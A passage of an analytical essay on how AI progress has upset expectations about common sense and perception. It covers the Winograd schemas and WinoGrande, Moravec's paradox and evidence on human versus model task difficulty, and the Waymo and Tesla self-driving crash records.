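Each test item consists of one sentence of the pair, picked at random, and a question with two possible answers. This blocks many shortcuts. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun will be right about one version and wrong about the other, so it scores 50% on average. A program that relies on any other clue shared by both versions also averages 50%.

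Levesque added further rules to exclude pairs in which the changed word gives the answer away. He disallowed "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with *carcinogenic* as the alternative, because pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic. He also disallowed a pair in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast or so slow, since *racecar* and *fast* often occur together in text.

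Levesque's group had several reasons to think a program would need common sense to solve the schemas. The schemas drew on many kinds of knowledge, such as which of two stacked sacks one must move first, or how a person should feel towards a friend who paid for college. People answered them effortlessly, but the reasoning looked intricate when written out in logic. The group also made a spillover claim. They believed that a system able to reason with this knowledge would know much else and have a means of acquiring the rest.

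Douglas Hofstadter, who had once expected a champion chess program to be generally intelligent, warned Davis in February 2011 that the Winograd Schema Challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Ed Hovy, a specialist in language processing, said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan, the lead author of the review, built the first system to do much better than chance while he was a graduate student.

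### How the schemas fell

The organisers held the competition only once, in 2016. Six systems attempted 60 pronoun problems taken from published texts, and the best scored 58%. This was a preliminary round, meant to precede the Winograd schemas themselves. Most of the other systems relied on knowledge entered by hand, but their developers had entered only what the published examples required, and these systems did no better than chance on new examples.

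In a 2019 experiment, Arpit Sharma's reasoning program solved 84.2% of the schemas when people prepared the sentences and supplied the background knowledge by hand. When software prepared the sentences, the same program solved fewer than half. The program's logic was good enough, and the bottleneck was getting the right knowledge to it in a usable form.

Language models, which learn by predicting words in very large collections of text, solved most Winograd schemas without anyone entering facts. In May 2019 Kocijan and his co-workers took BERT, a Google model, trained it further on pronoun problems and reached 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences. By November another group had reached 90.1% with a similar model and far more practice problems. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 88.3% in 2020 with no extra training on pronouns. In most studies, people score between 92% and 96%.

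Some of that success came from clues in the sentences. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that 37 of the 273 could be solved by word association, which the rules were meant to prevent. In one, a tree falls through a roof in a storm and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. Roofs and repairs often appear together in text, so a program can answer without understanding the scene. But these sentences alone can't explain the scores. A program that got all 37 right and guessed the other 236 would score about 57%. To reach 90.1%, it would need to solve roughly 89% of the 236.

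Yanai Elazar and colleagues blamed subtler causes: lax scoring, clues that had survived attempts to remove them, and knowledge that models picked up from their huge training texts. When they corrected for these, the models did markedly worse. Their experiments covered models trained on labelled examples of the task, so the results don't explain how GPT-3 managed without any.

### WinoGrande

The group that reached 90.1% built a harder test at the same time, *WinoGrande* (2019), which contains about 44,000 fill-in-the-blank problems in the style of the schemas. The team paid online workers to write the problems and gave each worker a random how-to article as a source of ideas, to vary the sentences. A second group of workers checked that people could answer them.

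According to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), the team then searched for leaked clues with a procedure called AfLite. They used a language model to turn each problem into a list of numbers and trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the collection. If more than three quarters of the classifiers got a problem right, it became a candidate for removal, because such simple classifiers were presumably exploiting patterns in the wording. Repeating this cut the collection to 12,282 problems, just over a quarter of its original size.

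At first the filter seemed to work, since people scored 94% and the best model 79.1%. By 2021 UNICORN had reached about 91%, but Kocijan and colleagues saw little progress in common-sense reasoning that could explain the gain.

They also found that the filter often threw out one sentence of a pair and kept the other, leaving 56% of the remaining problems without a partner. An unpaired problem loses the safeguard in Levesque's design, because a clue anywhere in the sentence can then point reliably to the answer. Some sentences were poor to begin with. In one, a waiter could not cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the question is whether the tables or the tablecloths were square.

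Later results suggest that WinoGrande scores reflect practice at least as much as general ability. *WinoWhat* (2025), which rewords the problems to make a new test, lists a score of 87.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4. That is lower than the score of UNICORN, an older and far less capable system whose developers had trained it on problems of this kind, though the two figures may come from different parts of the collection.

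### Whether the models reason

Kocijan and colleagues conclude that the challenge was natural for people and easy to mark, but failed as a test of common sense. They trace the mistake to their assumption that a machine would have to work out what a pronoun refers to the way people seem to, by using knowledge of sizes and motives. They also admit that the schemas cover only a small part of common sense. Only one is about what somebody believes about somebody else's beliefs, and almost none involve ethics or crafts.

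Hofstadter and Hovy had objected, years before any program did well, that a narrow test would attract narrow solutions. Their objection therefore can't be put down to the AI effect, in which a test loses its authority as soon as a machine passes it. The review could look like a case of that effect, since it retreats a long way from what its authors expected in 2011.

The review's evidence that the models lack reasoning is thinner and older. Models that named the right referent often could not choose the correct explanation for it, and GPT-3 failed on an example from a 1972 thesis. Both findings concern systems several generations behind those of 2026, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

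Lenat was right that books rarely state the obvious, but what people write still depends on it. Stories put toys in playpens and never a playpen in a toy box, even if no one writes that playpens are larger than toy boxes. Learning this regularity would help a system predict such text, whether or not the system stores anything like one of Cyc's rules.

The same training improved translation and pronoun resolution within a few years of each other, as one would expect if both had lacked the same thing. But neither success produced the other, and the schemas did not give any system a way to acquire the rest of common sense, as their designers had hoped they would. The diagnosis that both tasks lacked the same thing was good, but the tests people built on it were poor guides to how much was still missing.

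Kocijan and colleagues suggest that a better test might check whether a system can apply the same knowledge to different tasks. For example, the fact that a large object won't fit into a small container applies to reading about a trophy, planning how to load a van and programming a robot to pack boxes. A model that learned this fact only for resolving pronouns would fail at the other two tasks. Such a test would need longer, open-ended tasks or interactive questioning, and somebody would have to judge the answers, a difficulty Levesque designed his schemas to avoid.

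## Seeing and moving: Moravec's paradox

Machines lacked other everyday abilities besides common sense. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote that computers could fairly easily reach an adult's level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in seeing and moving about. People now call this *Moravec's paradox* and usually state it more broadly, saying that what people find hard tends to be easy for computers, and vice versa.

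When the founders of AI chose chess, they assumed that the harder a task is for people, the more intelligence it needs. Moravec thought this assumption was misleading. Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that by 1965 programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems about as well as college freshmen. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers, and the best programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but nobody there could build a reliable machine to move the pieces.

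Moravec also tried to put the disparity in numbers. He compared the circuits that detect edges and motion in the human retina with computer programs that do the same job, and estimated that matching the retina would take a billion calculations a second. Scaling this up, he put the whole brain at ten trillion. He estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times worse at perceiving, moving and common sense.

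Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, animals have had to see and move to survive, so large parts of the brain do these things extremely well. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. Few people notice how impressive seeing is, because everyone can do it.

### Old skills under strong selection

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), published by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, develops this explanation into a way of forecasting. Erdil starts from the size of the human genome, which he puts at about 400 megabytes. Recording the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes, so he argues that genes can't contain a person's skills and can only specify how the brain is laid out and how it learns.

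He then compares the brain's learning with that of AI systems. A brain carries out roughly $10^{23}$ to $10^{25}$ operations by the age of 30. The leading AI systems use more than that in training and see far more data. If the brain learned no more efficiently, these systems would already be better than people at everything, so the brain must have much better algorithms for at least some tasks.

Erdil expects those to be old tasks at which doing better strongly improved an animal's chances of leaving offspring. Basic communication is old but doesn't meet the second condition, because a good communicator among bad ones gains little. Computers also exchange information far faster than people can. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, while the kind of reasoning that separates humans from chimpanzees is too recent.

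Erdil also explains why the paradox surprises people. Strong evolutionary selection for an ability leaves everyone at roughly the same level, and we tend to call a task easy when the best performers are only a little better than the rest of us. One mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anyone else's. Erdil therefore proposes that a large gap between the median person and the best, given equal training, is a rough sign that machines will take over a task early.

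That sign is hard to interpret in the cases where a forecaster would need it. A professional footballer is vastly better at football than the median adult, even though the game consists of running, seeing and kicking. The median adult hasn't had a footballer's training, so we don't know how much of the gap would remain if they had. Erdil treats the gap as one signal among many, which seems right.

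### Vision after 2012

Machines matched people at one large part of vision years before they could hold a conversation. By the evolutionary argument, vision should have been among the last abilities machines acquired, because it is as old as any skill Moravec named. It was also one of Raymond's two examples of an AI-complete problem.

In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's five guesses. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs. It got 15.3% of the test images wrong, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. By 2015 a Microsoft network had cut the error to 3.6%. Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student at Stanford, had practised on the categories and got 5.1% wrong when he labelled 1,500 of the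 images.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that researchers had worked out most of the science behind this in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. But training large networks only became practical with graphics processors, chips that hardly anyone used for AI until shortly before 2012.

Erdil's account can accommodate the early success, because he also expects machines to take over a task sooner when they can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and the internet was full of photographs. But the two causes in his theory can lead to opposite predictions, and it has no rule for weighing them. Someone applying it in 2010 could have predicted either that object recognition would come early or that it would come late.

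The 2015 network could only assign a picture one of 1,000 labels. It named objects without general intelligence, so the claim that vision requires general intelligence is false for that version of vision. Shapiro had made his claim only for interpretation in a broad sense, which the classifiers were far from achieving. In 2019, researchers at MIT and IBM published ObjectNet, a test set of household objects photographed at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. The accuracy of leading classifiers dropped by 40 to 45% on it. A defender of the AI-complete label can fairly reply that ImageNet was too easy a test of seeing.

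The method was useful for far more tasks than any one system built with it. Engineers went on to train neural networks on graphics processors for Go, translation and language in general. In a loose sense, this fulfilled the production claim, though every new use needed its own data and years of work. The broader ability to answer questions about pictures arrived about a decade after the ImageNet result, in language models trained on images as well as text.

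### Robots

In 1991 Moravec forecast that the first "universal robots" would appear between 2000 and 2010. They would run on computers doing a billion calculations a second, and would clean bathrooms, cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients and tune up cars. Robots that learn from experience would follow by 2020, and by 2030 robots would rehearse a job in simulation before doing it. Desktop computers reached a billion calculations a second around 2000, but the robots did not appear.

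Moravec may have underestimated the brain's processing power. Erdil estimates it at between $10^{14}$ and $10^{16}$ operations a second, 10 to 1,000 times Moravec's figure. But he also notes that one H100, a chip widely used to train AI, has similar raw processing power. If Erdil's estimate is right, a lack of raw speed no longer explains why robots are clumsy.

Robots were still clumsy in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, in which entrants wrote software to steer a simulated two-armed robot through 50 household chores. The chores involved finding things, carrying them and using both hands. The organisers named the chores in advance, supplied 200 recordings of people steering the robot through each one, and gave partial credit for unfinished work. The winning entry scored 26%. The simulation also left out problems a real robot would face, such as worn motors or a dirty camera.

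Robots do better on a few chores that their developers have trained them to do. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that its robots could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso on a professional machine. The company had trained the robots partly on their own attempts at each task, which more than doubled the rate at which they completed some of the tasks. These results come from the company's own tests, and they fit a familiar pattern in which a general method produces one skill at a time and someone has to collect the practice data for the next.

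Narayanan warns against reading much into the slow progress in robotics. Researchers also used to cite vision as proof of Moravec's paradox, but they stopped when deep learning succeeded at it. Robotics could have a similar breakthrough, and he calls it "false comfort" to assume that manual jobs are safe.

### Erdil's forecasts

In December 2024 Erdil listed the work he expected AI to automate, in whole or in part, earlier than the rest:

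- the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research
- software engineering
- novels, music, digital images and other art that needs no physical skill
- large parts of senior management, mainly the parts that people can do remotely

He expected automation to take longer to replace car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, but he did not count teachers and pharmacists as protected. They also work in person, but their work requires little dexterity. He predicted that managers would become much more productive, and that people would keep these jobs for legal and social reasons.

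Software engineering supports his view most clearly. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task takes a skilled person when a model has a 50% chance of completing it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports a figure of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and the figure for newer models kept growing exponentially up to METR's last update of the chart in May 2026. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts contest mathematics in the same fast-improving group, though a contest problem has a known answer and a research problem usually doesn't.

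The best evidence for art and management comes from *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 41 language models attempted more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and people with experience of the job rated the results. The table shows how often a rater judged that a manager would accept the work without edits.

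| Job family | Accepted without edits | Average length of task (hours) | Erdil's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% | 16.3 | early |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 | early |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 | early |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 57.4% | 14.1 | early |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4% | 12.1 | late |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 | late |

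The order looks like the reverse of Erdil's forecast, and task length explains only part of it. Mertens and colleagues found that a task ten times as long is about 6.6 percentage points less likely to succeed, which accounts for roughly 4 points of the 13-point gap between computing and repair.

But the survey covers only tasks that a model can do largely in text, which for a mechanic presumably means work like writing up an estimate, not replacing a gearbox. So the figures don't count against Erdil's prediction about manual work, and the BEHAVIOR result supports it. The figures do suggest that within office work, his favoured fields had no special advantage up to late 2025. Raters may also have held a manager's strategy memo to a higher standard than a repair estimate.

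### Which tasks people count

Narayanan's main objection is that nobody has ever tested Moravec's paradox, and that it describes which problems AI researchers find interesting.

A proper test of Moravec's paradox would take a sample of tasks and plot how hard each is for people against how hard it is for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses, and programmers solve these without publishing papers about them. Many are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts, and serious researchers mostly leave these alone because they make no progress. Researchers do talk about tasks that are easy for only one side, such as football, which machines still can't play, and web search, which is useful because people can't do it. Anyone who looks only at these tasks will see a strong negative relationship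 between difficulty for people and difficulty for machines.

A small calculation shows how strong the illusion can be. Sort tasks into a grid with two rows (easy or hard for people) and two columns (easy or hard for machines). Put $a$ tasks in each of the two cells where people and machines agree, and $d$ in each of the two where they disagree. The correlation between the two kinds of difficulty is then

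$$r = \frac{a - d}{a + d}.$$

With 100 tasks in every cell, $r = 0$, so whether a task is easy for people does not help predict whether it is easy for machines. Suppose researchers discuss all the tasks on which people and machines differ but only 10 from each cell where they agree. The correlation among the discussed tasks is $(10 - 100)/(10 + 100) \approx -0.82$. Of the discussed tasks that are easy for people, 91% are hard for machines, compared with 50% in the full set.

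Selection can even reverse the sign of the correlation. If each cell where people and machines agree holds 300 tasks and each cell where they disagree holds 100, the true correlation is $+0.5$. If we keep only a tenth of the tasks on which they agree and all of those on which they disagree, it becomes about $-0.54$.

This shows that selection could produce the paradox, but not that it did, because nobody knows how many tasks belong in each cell. I doubt anyone could count them. Adding two single-digit numbers could count as one task or a hundred, and the size of the easy-for-both cell depends on that choice. A correlation over "all tasks" therefore has no definite value until someone specifies the list.

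The objection is also stronger against the popular slogan than against Moravec's own claim. He compared reasoning with acting in the physical world and predicted that acting would be harder for machines. That can be true even if some tasks are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both. So Narayanan's claim that the paradox has no predictive power seems too strong. In 1988 it implied that fluent reasoning programs would come before capable household robots, and in 2026 the robots are still behind.

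When Moravec wrote about reasoning, he had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which worked out how to stack blocks under a complete set of rules. Narayanan's better argument is that such programs work only in closed domains like chess, where the rules are fixed and a machine can check at once whether it has succeeded. Law and medicine are open-ended. No program can write a million legal arguments and learn immediately which ones were good, and a medical system can't get far ahead of what medicine knows. Reasoning in these fields also draws on common sense, which Moravec himself considered hard for machines. On this view, how hard a skill is for machines depends more on whether its domain is closed than on how long ago the skill evolved.

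### Measuring the agreement

Several groups have measured whether people and models find the same things difficult, using tasks that a computer can present. METR's data show the closest agreement. Kwa and colleagues used 170 software and research tasks, ranging from a three-second task, picking a shell script out of four file names, to jobs that take many hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and ran each model about eight times on each one. The logarithm of the human time accounts for roughly 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate.

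That figure is partly a product of the wide range of task lengths. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of time. The time a task takes humans still predicted its difficulty well overall, but almost not at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose limit moves from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose limit moves from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both limits grew tenfold.

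Even in software, human judgements of difficulty don't always predict which tasks a model will fail. METR found that the time a person needs predicts model failure well in programming contests, but that the price of a freelance coding job did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. Clip length had little effect in video understanding, where Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of half an hour to an hour. Clip length is a poor measure of human effort, though, since a person can skip through a long video.

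Success depends much less on task length in open-ended office work. Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to their survey and to METR's data. A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27 in the survey and by 1.08 in METR's tasks, which would reduce a 60% chance of success to about 53% and 34% respectively. In about half of the job families, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Errors in the raters' time estimates would also flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that a typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. They think a more likely cause is that METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, which fits Narayanan's distinction between closed and open-ended domains.

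Studies of single questions give mixed results. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared families of language models and found that questions easy for people were generally easy for the models too. But even the later models, which were larger and trained to follow instructions, had no range of easy questions where a user could count on them to be right. Users therefore could not safely make the natural assumption that a model that solves a hard problem can also solve easy ones.

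Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures in o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models that came out too late for the study. They call these anecdotes, and developers have since replaced all of those models, so the study is best read as a record of how models performed in 2024.

More recent work also finds that tasks that are hard for people tend to be hard for models. *HUME* (2025) compares people and models on 19 combinations of text-processing task and language, and reports a rank correlation of 0.52 between their scores (1 would mean the same order of difficulty, 0 no relation). *The Shared Word* (2026) uses Dutch word puzzles, each with three human judgements. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized model, solved 46.8% of the puzzles that all three judgements got right and 17.8% of those that all three got wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that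 all three got wrong. At least on these puzzles, then, how hard a puzzle is for people becomes a poorer guide to what a model can't do as the model gets stronger.

In some settings, how hard a task is for people is unrelated to how hard it is for models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) finds that, for pupils' short written answers, how well human markers agree with each other doesn't predict how well a model will agree with them. People disagree when the marking rules are vague, while models are more likely to make mistakes because of children's spelling. Models are also bad at judging what people will find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), different models' estimates of the difficulty of medical-licensing, English and SAT questions matched each other better than they matched students' results.

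None of these studies found the pattern the slogan implies, that tasks harder for people are reliably easier for models. But nearly all of them compare tasks of the same kind, whereas Moravec compared different kinds. Of two programs, the one that is harder for people to write may also be harder for machines, and the same may be true of tidying two cupboards. Programming could still be harder than tidying for people and easier than tidying for machines.

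METR's comparison of domains comes closer to what Moravec meant. In March 2025 the leading models could manage tasks of 50 to 200 minutes in software, contest mathematics and science questions. When they had to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, they could only manage tasks 40 to 100 times shorter, so a couple of minutes of clicking was about as hard for them as a couple of hours of programming. Part of the difficulty was seeing and moving on a small scale, since 75% of the failures in one of the two computer-use tests involved inaccurate clicks. The length of the computer-use tasks they could manage was growing about as fast as in software, but was about two years behind. Driving was improving much more slowly.

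A forecaster can therefore make some use of human difficulty. If a program can check the answers to two jobs, models will probably take longer to master the one that takes a skilled person longer, particularly if one takes minutes and the other a full day. Human time is little help in comparing two pieces of open-ended writing, and no help in comparing a week of programming with ten minutes of laundry. Forecasters have to make comparisons of that last kind to judge whether the last gaps will close together.

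## Self-driving cars

Most adults can learn to drive in a few months, but much of driving is seeing and moving, which Moravec expected to be hard for machines. Driving also takes some of the everyday knowledge that Lenat tried to write down for Cyc. A driver has to know, for example, that a child may follow a ball into the road, and that a police officer waving cars through a junction overrules the traffic light. People who call driving AI-complete are usually thinking of this need for everyday knowledge.

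### The argument from rare events

Ordinary driving is repetitive, so a machine can learn it from examples. But drivers also keep encountering situations that no developer has seen, which engineers call *edge cases*. People handle these by understanding what is going on. Some people therefore argue that a car able to drive anywhere, in any conditions, must understand the world in the same general way.

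In *When Will Self-Driving Cars Dominate Our Roads?*, Shwartz compares the problem of self-driving to the one the airline pilot Chesley Sullenberger faced in 2009, when geese destroyed his engines at 2,900 feet. Nobody had trained him for that situation, so he relied on a few basic rules and common sense. On LessWrong, the contributor kraemahz asked whether full self-driving is "AGI-complete", meaning that it requires artificial general intelligence. Another contributor replied that a car makes only the kinds of decisions that people make in a few seconds, which leaves out much of what a general intelligence could do.

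The roboticist Rodney Brooks accepts that a machine with human-level intelligence ought to be able to drive, but not that a machine needs such intelligence to drive. People who make this argument conflate the two claims. Brooks still expected edge cases to delay fully driverless cars for a very long time. One can therefore accept that rare events are the hard part of driving and reject the second claim.

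Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave the claim its best-known form. CleanTechnica's *Elon Has Been Dropping Hints About Real-World AI* (2021) records his March 2021 tweet that Tesla was "solving a major part of real-world AI". Fox Business' *Tesla’s Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet* quotes his reason for thinking this necessary, that the road system was designed for eyes and brains. On an earnings call he said that solving self-driving meant solving "a pretty significant part of artificial intelligence". This is weaker than AI-completeness because it covers only part of AI. He also appears to have expected the work to carry over beyond cars, since the LessWrong reply recalls him saying that Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would run on basically the same AI.

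### How Waymo made the problem smaller

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. Engineers grade automation on a scale from 0 to 5. Waymo's cars are at Level 4: they do all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions. Level 5 cars, which would drive under all conditions, do not yet exist, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

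Each of the conditions Waymo operates under reduces how much its cars need to understand. The cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped, so they know where the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights are and mainly have to work out what is moving or has changed. They carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, as well as radar and cameras. A car that measures distance directly can avoid an object without identifying it, whereas a car with only cameras has to interpret images to work out distances. Waymo also started in places with little snow and, for most of its history, kept largely to surface streets.

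People supply some of the remaining understanding. When a car can't interpret a scene, it can contact a staff member, who views the scene remotely and offers advice. In a February 2026 letter to a US senator, Waymo said that these staff do not drive the car and that the software may reject their suggestions, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. Waymo described one exception, a tool for moving a blocked car forward at up to 2 miles an hour, which it said it had used only in training. Asking for help works because the car can usually slow down and stop, which Sullenberger's plane could not do.

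According to IIHS, the service then opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. It reached 14 cities in September 2026, when Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). A month later, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

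Waymo has solved taxi driving in selected parts of some cities, but not driving on every road in all weather without a human to ask for help.

### The crash record

Two sets of crash figures matter most. The more recent comes from Waymo itself and covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to June 2026. Waymo had driven one million such miles by early 2023, and it drove about 50 million in the last three months of the period.

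Waymo counts every crash it has to report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whoever was at fault. It compares these with a human crash rate based on police-recorded crashes and estimated mileage in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for injuries. Without that correction, its injury crash rate would be roughly 74% below the human rate instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for other outcomes, so the human rates for those are probably too low.

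IIHS, which car insurers fund, made its own comparison over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even scraped undercarriages, so IIHS researchers reviewed 736 crashes from all the operators and kept only the 22% that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Of these, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

| Outcome | Computed by | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
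|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Crash a person would report to police | IIHS | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The IIHS figure depends on the researchers' judgement about what people report, and it varies widely between cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there were few crashes. But for injury crashes, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

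A third comparison uses insurance claims instead of police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied claims over 25.3 million miles. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and its advantage over people driving the newest cars was nearly as large.

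Waymo's advantage is largest where human drivers misjudge or fail to look. It had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected of human drivers. The reduction in rear-end crashes was only 48%.

None of this proves that the cars are better than a sober, attentive driver, because the human average includes drunk and sleepy ones. Waymo also says it has too few miles to compare deaths separately. Its cars often travel empty, nearly half the time in California (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), so fewer people are on board to be hurt. That can't explain the airbag figures, though, since airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

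Some self-driving failures don't cause crashes. Hawkins, in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, describes Waymo cars that passed school buses even after a recall, and one that blocked an ambulance. The AI-complete claim has more to do with judging what a school bus or an ambulance needs from other drivers than with avoiding collisions, and crash statistics measure that judgment poorly.

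### Tesla's attempt at the general version

Tesla planned the reverse of Waymo's approach. In April 2024, Musk told investors to think of the company in terms of "solving autonomy" and then turning it on for a gigantic fleet (Fortune, 2024). Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone because Musk considered lidar expensive and unnecessary. If driving were one problem with one solution, Tesla's strategy would be sensible and Waymo's city-by-city work would be wasted.

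So far Tesla's driverless service has grown much as Waymo's did. It opened in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car monitoring the driving, and in January 2026 Tesla began running some cars without one. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* reports a company count of 3.1 million driverless miles by 18 October in six cities in Texas and Florida, with about two thirds of the miles in Austin. Rides are mainly in limited areas, at low speeds and off the highways, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. Tesla's remote staff can take over the driving, and five of its reported collisions happened while they were driving. In December Tesla claimed more than 10 million autonomous miles but did not say whether that included supervised rides, according to UA.News' *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous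 miles*.

Tesla says its robotaxis injured nobody in 3.1 million miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes. Tesla counts only collisions in which the robotaxi made first contact, which excludes one that put a person in hospital. The distance is also too short to settle much about serious harm. At the human rate in Waymo's table, drivers would average about 0.65 serious-injury crashes over that distance and would have none about half the time.

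Claims that Tesla's cars are several times worse than people also have problems. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles up to January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles, and other outlets compared similar figures with a human rate of one every 200,000 to 500,000. But the Tesla count includes minor bumps. If 22% of its crashes were serious enough to be reported to the police, the share IIHS found for the whole industry, Tesla's rate would be 3.9 per million miles, close to the human rate of 4.06. The true share is probably higher, since NHTSA has stopped requiring reports of the most trivial incidents, and employees in the cars presumably prevented some crashes. Tesla's record is therefore compatible with its cars driving somewhat worse than people, and there is no sign yet that they match Waymo's.

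### Forecasts and the cause of the delay

"Demoware is easy; production software is hard," Musk told Fortune (2015), adding that the software had to work on millions of roads in winter, rain and dust. His later forecasts treated the hard part as nearly over. In late 2016 Tesla released a video suggesting that its self-driving software needed only fine-tuning, but a lead engineer later told a court that the video was doctored. In July 2020 Musk was confident of having "the basic functionality for level 5 autonomy complete this year" (TechTalks, *Why deep learning won’t give us level 5 self-driving cars*, 2020). In 2025 he promised a taxi service for half the American population by the end of the year. At the end of that year Tesla had cars in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, all with an employee on board.

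Waymo took 11 years to go from the start of the project to a public service. Chris Urmson, who once led the project, later expected driverless cars to spread gradually over 30 to 50 years.

Rare events account for most of the delay. Fortune (2024) cited volunteers' records suggesting that a Tesla with the latest software at the time could go no more than 125 miles before its driver had to step in. A human driver has a police-reportable crash about once every 250,000 miles, according to IIHS figures. Not every intervention prevents a crash, but a car can look competent on any test drive and still be far from safe without a driver.

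Accidents also set companies back. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a woman 20 feet after a human driver hit her, as Streetsblog USA (2026) recounts. Cruise's chief executive called the accident an edge case. The robotaxi service has since shut down.

### Does driving require general intelligence?

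Waymo completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September 2026 with a system built only to drive cars, so automating city taxi driving does not require general intelligence. Gary Marcus, writing in Communications of the ACM, called it "insane" to scale up to driving everywhere without a solution to edge cases, and Cruise's failure supports his warning. But Waymo has since expanded a long way by limiting which edge cases its cars meet and handing some of the rest to people.

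Defenders of the claim can answer that this concedes their point, because the car requests help from a human when a situation calls for general understanding. Waymo says that remote assistance is part of the reason it could expand safely. Judging this reply requires knowing how often the cars request help, and whether they do so less as the fleet gains experience. Tesla does not disclose how often its remote operators step in.

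The unrestricted driving task also needs a fair definition. People postpone trips in blizzards, get lost on unfamiliar roads and phone for help when a road is blocked. A car that did the same would match a human driver, even though it couldn't drive anywhere in any conditions. A stricter definition may well make driving require general intelligence, but most licensed drivers wouldn't meet it.

Waymo's expansion hasn't stalled, which suggests that each new stretch of road doesn't require a new kind of understanding. But the company chose easier places first, and the five areas in its crash figures get no appreciable snow, unlike Denver.

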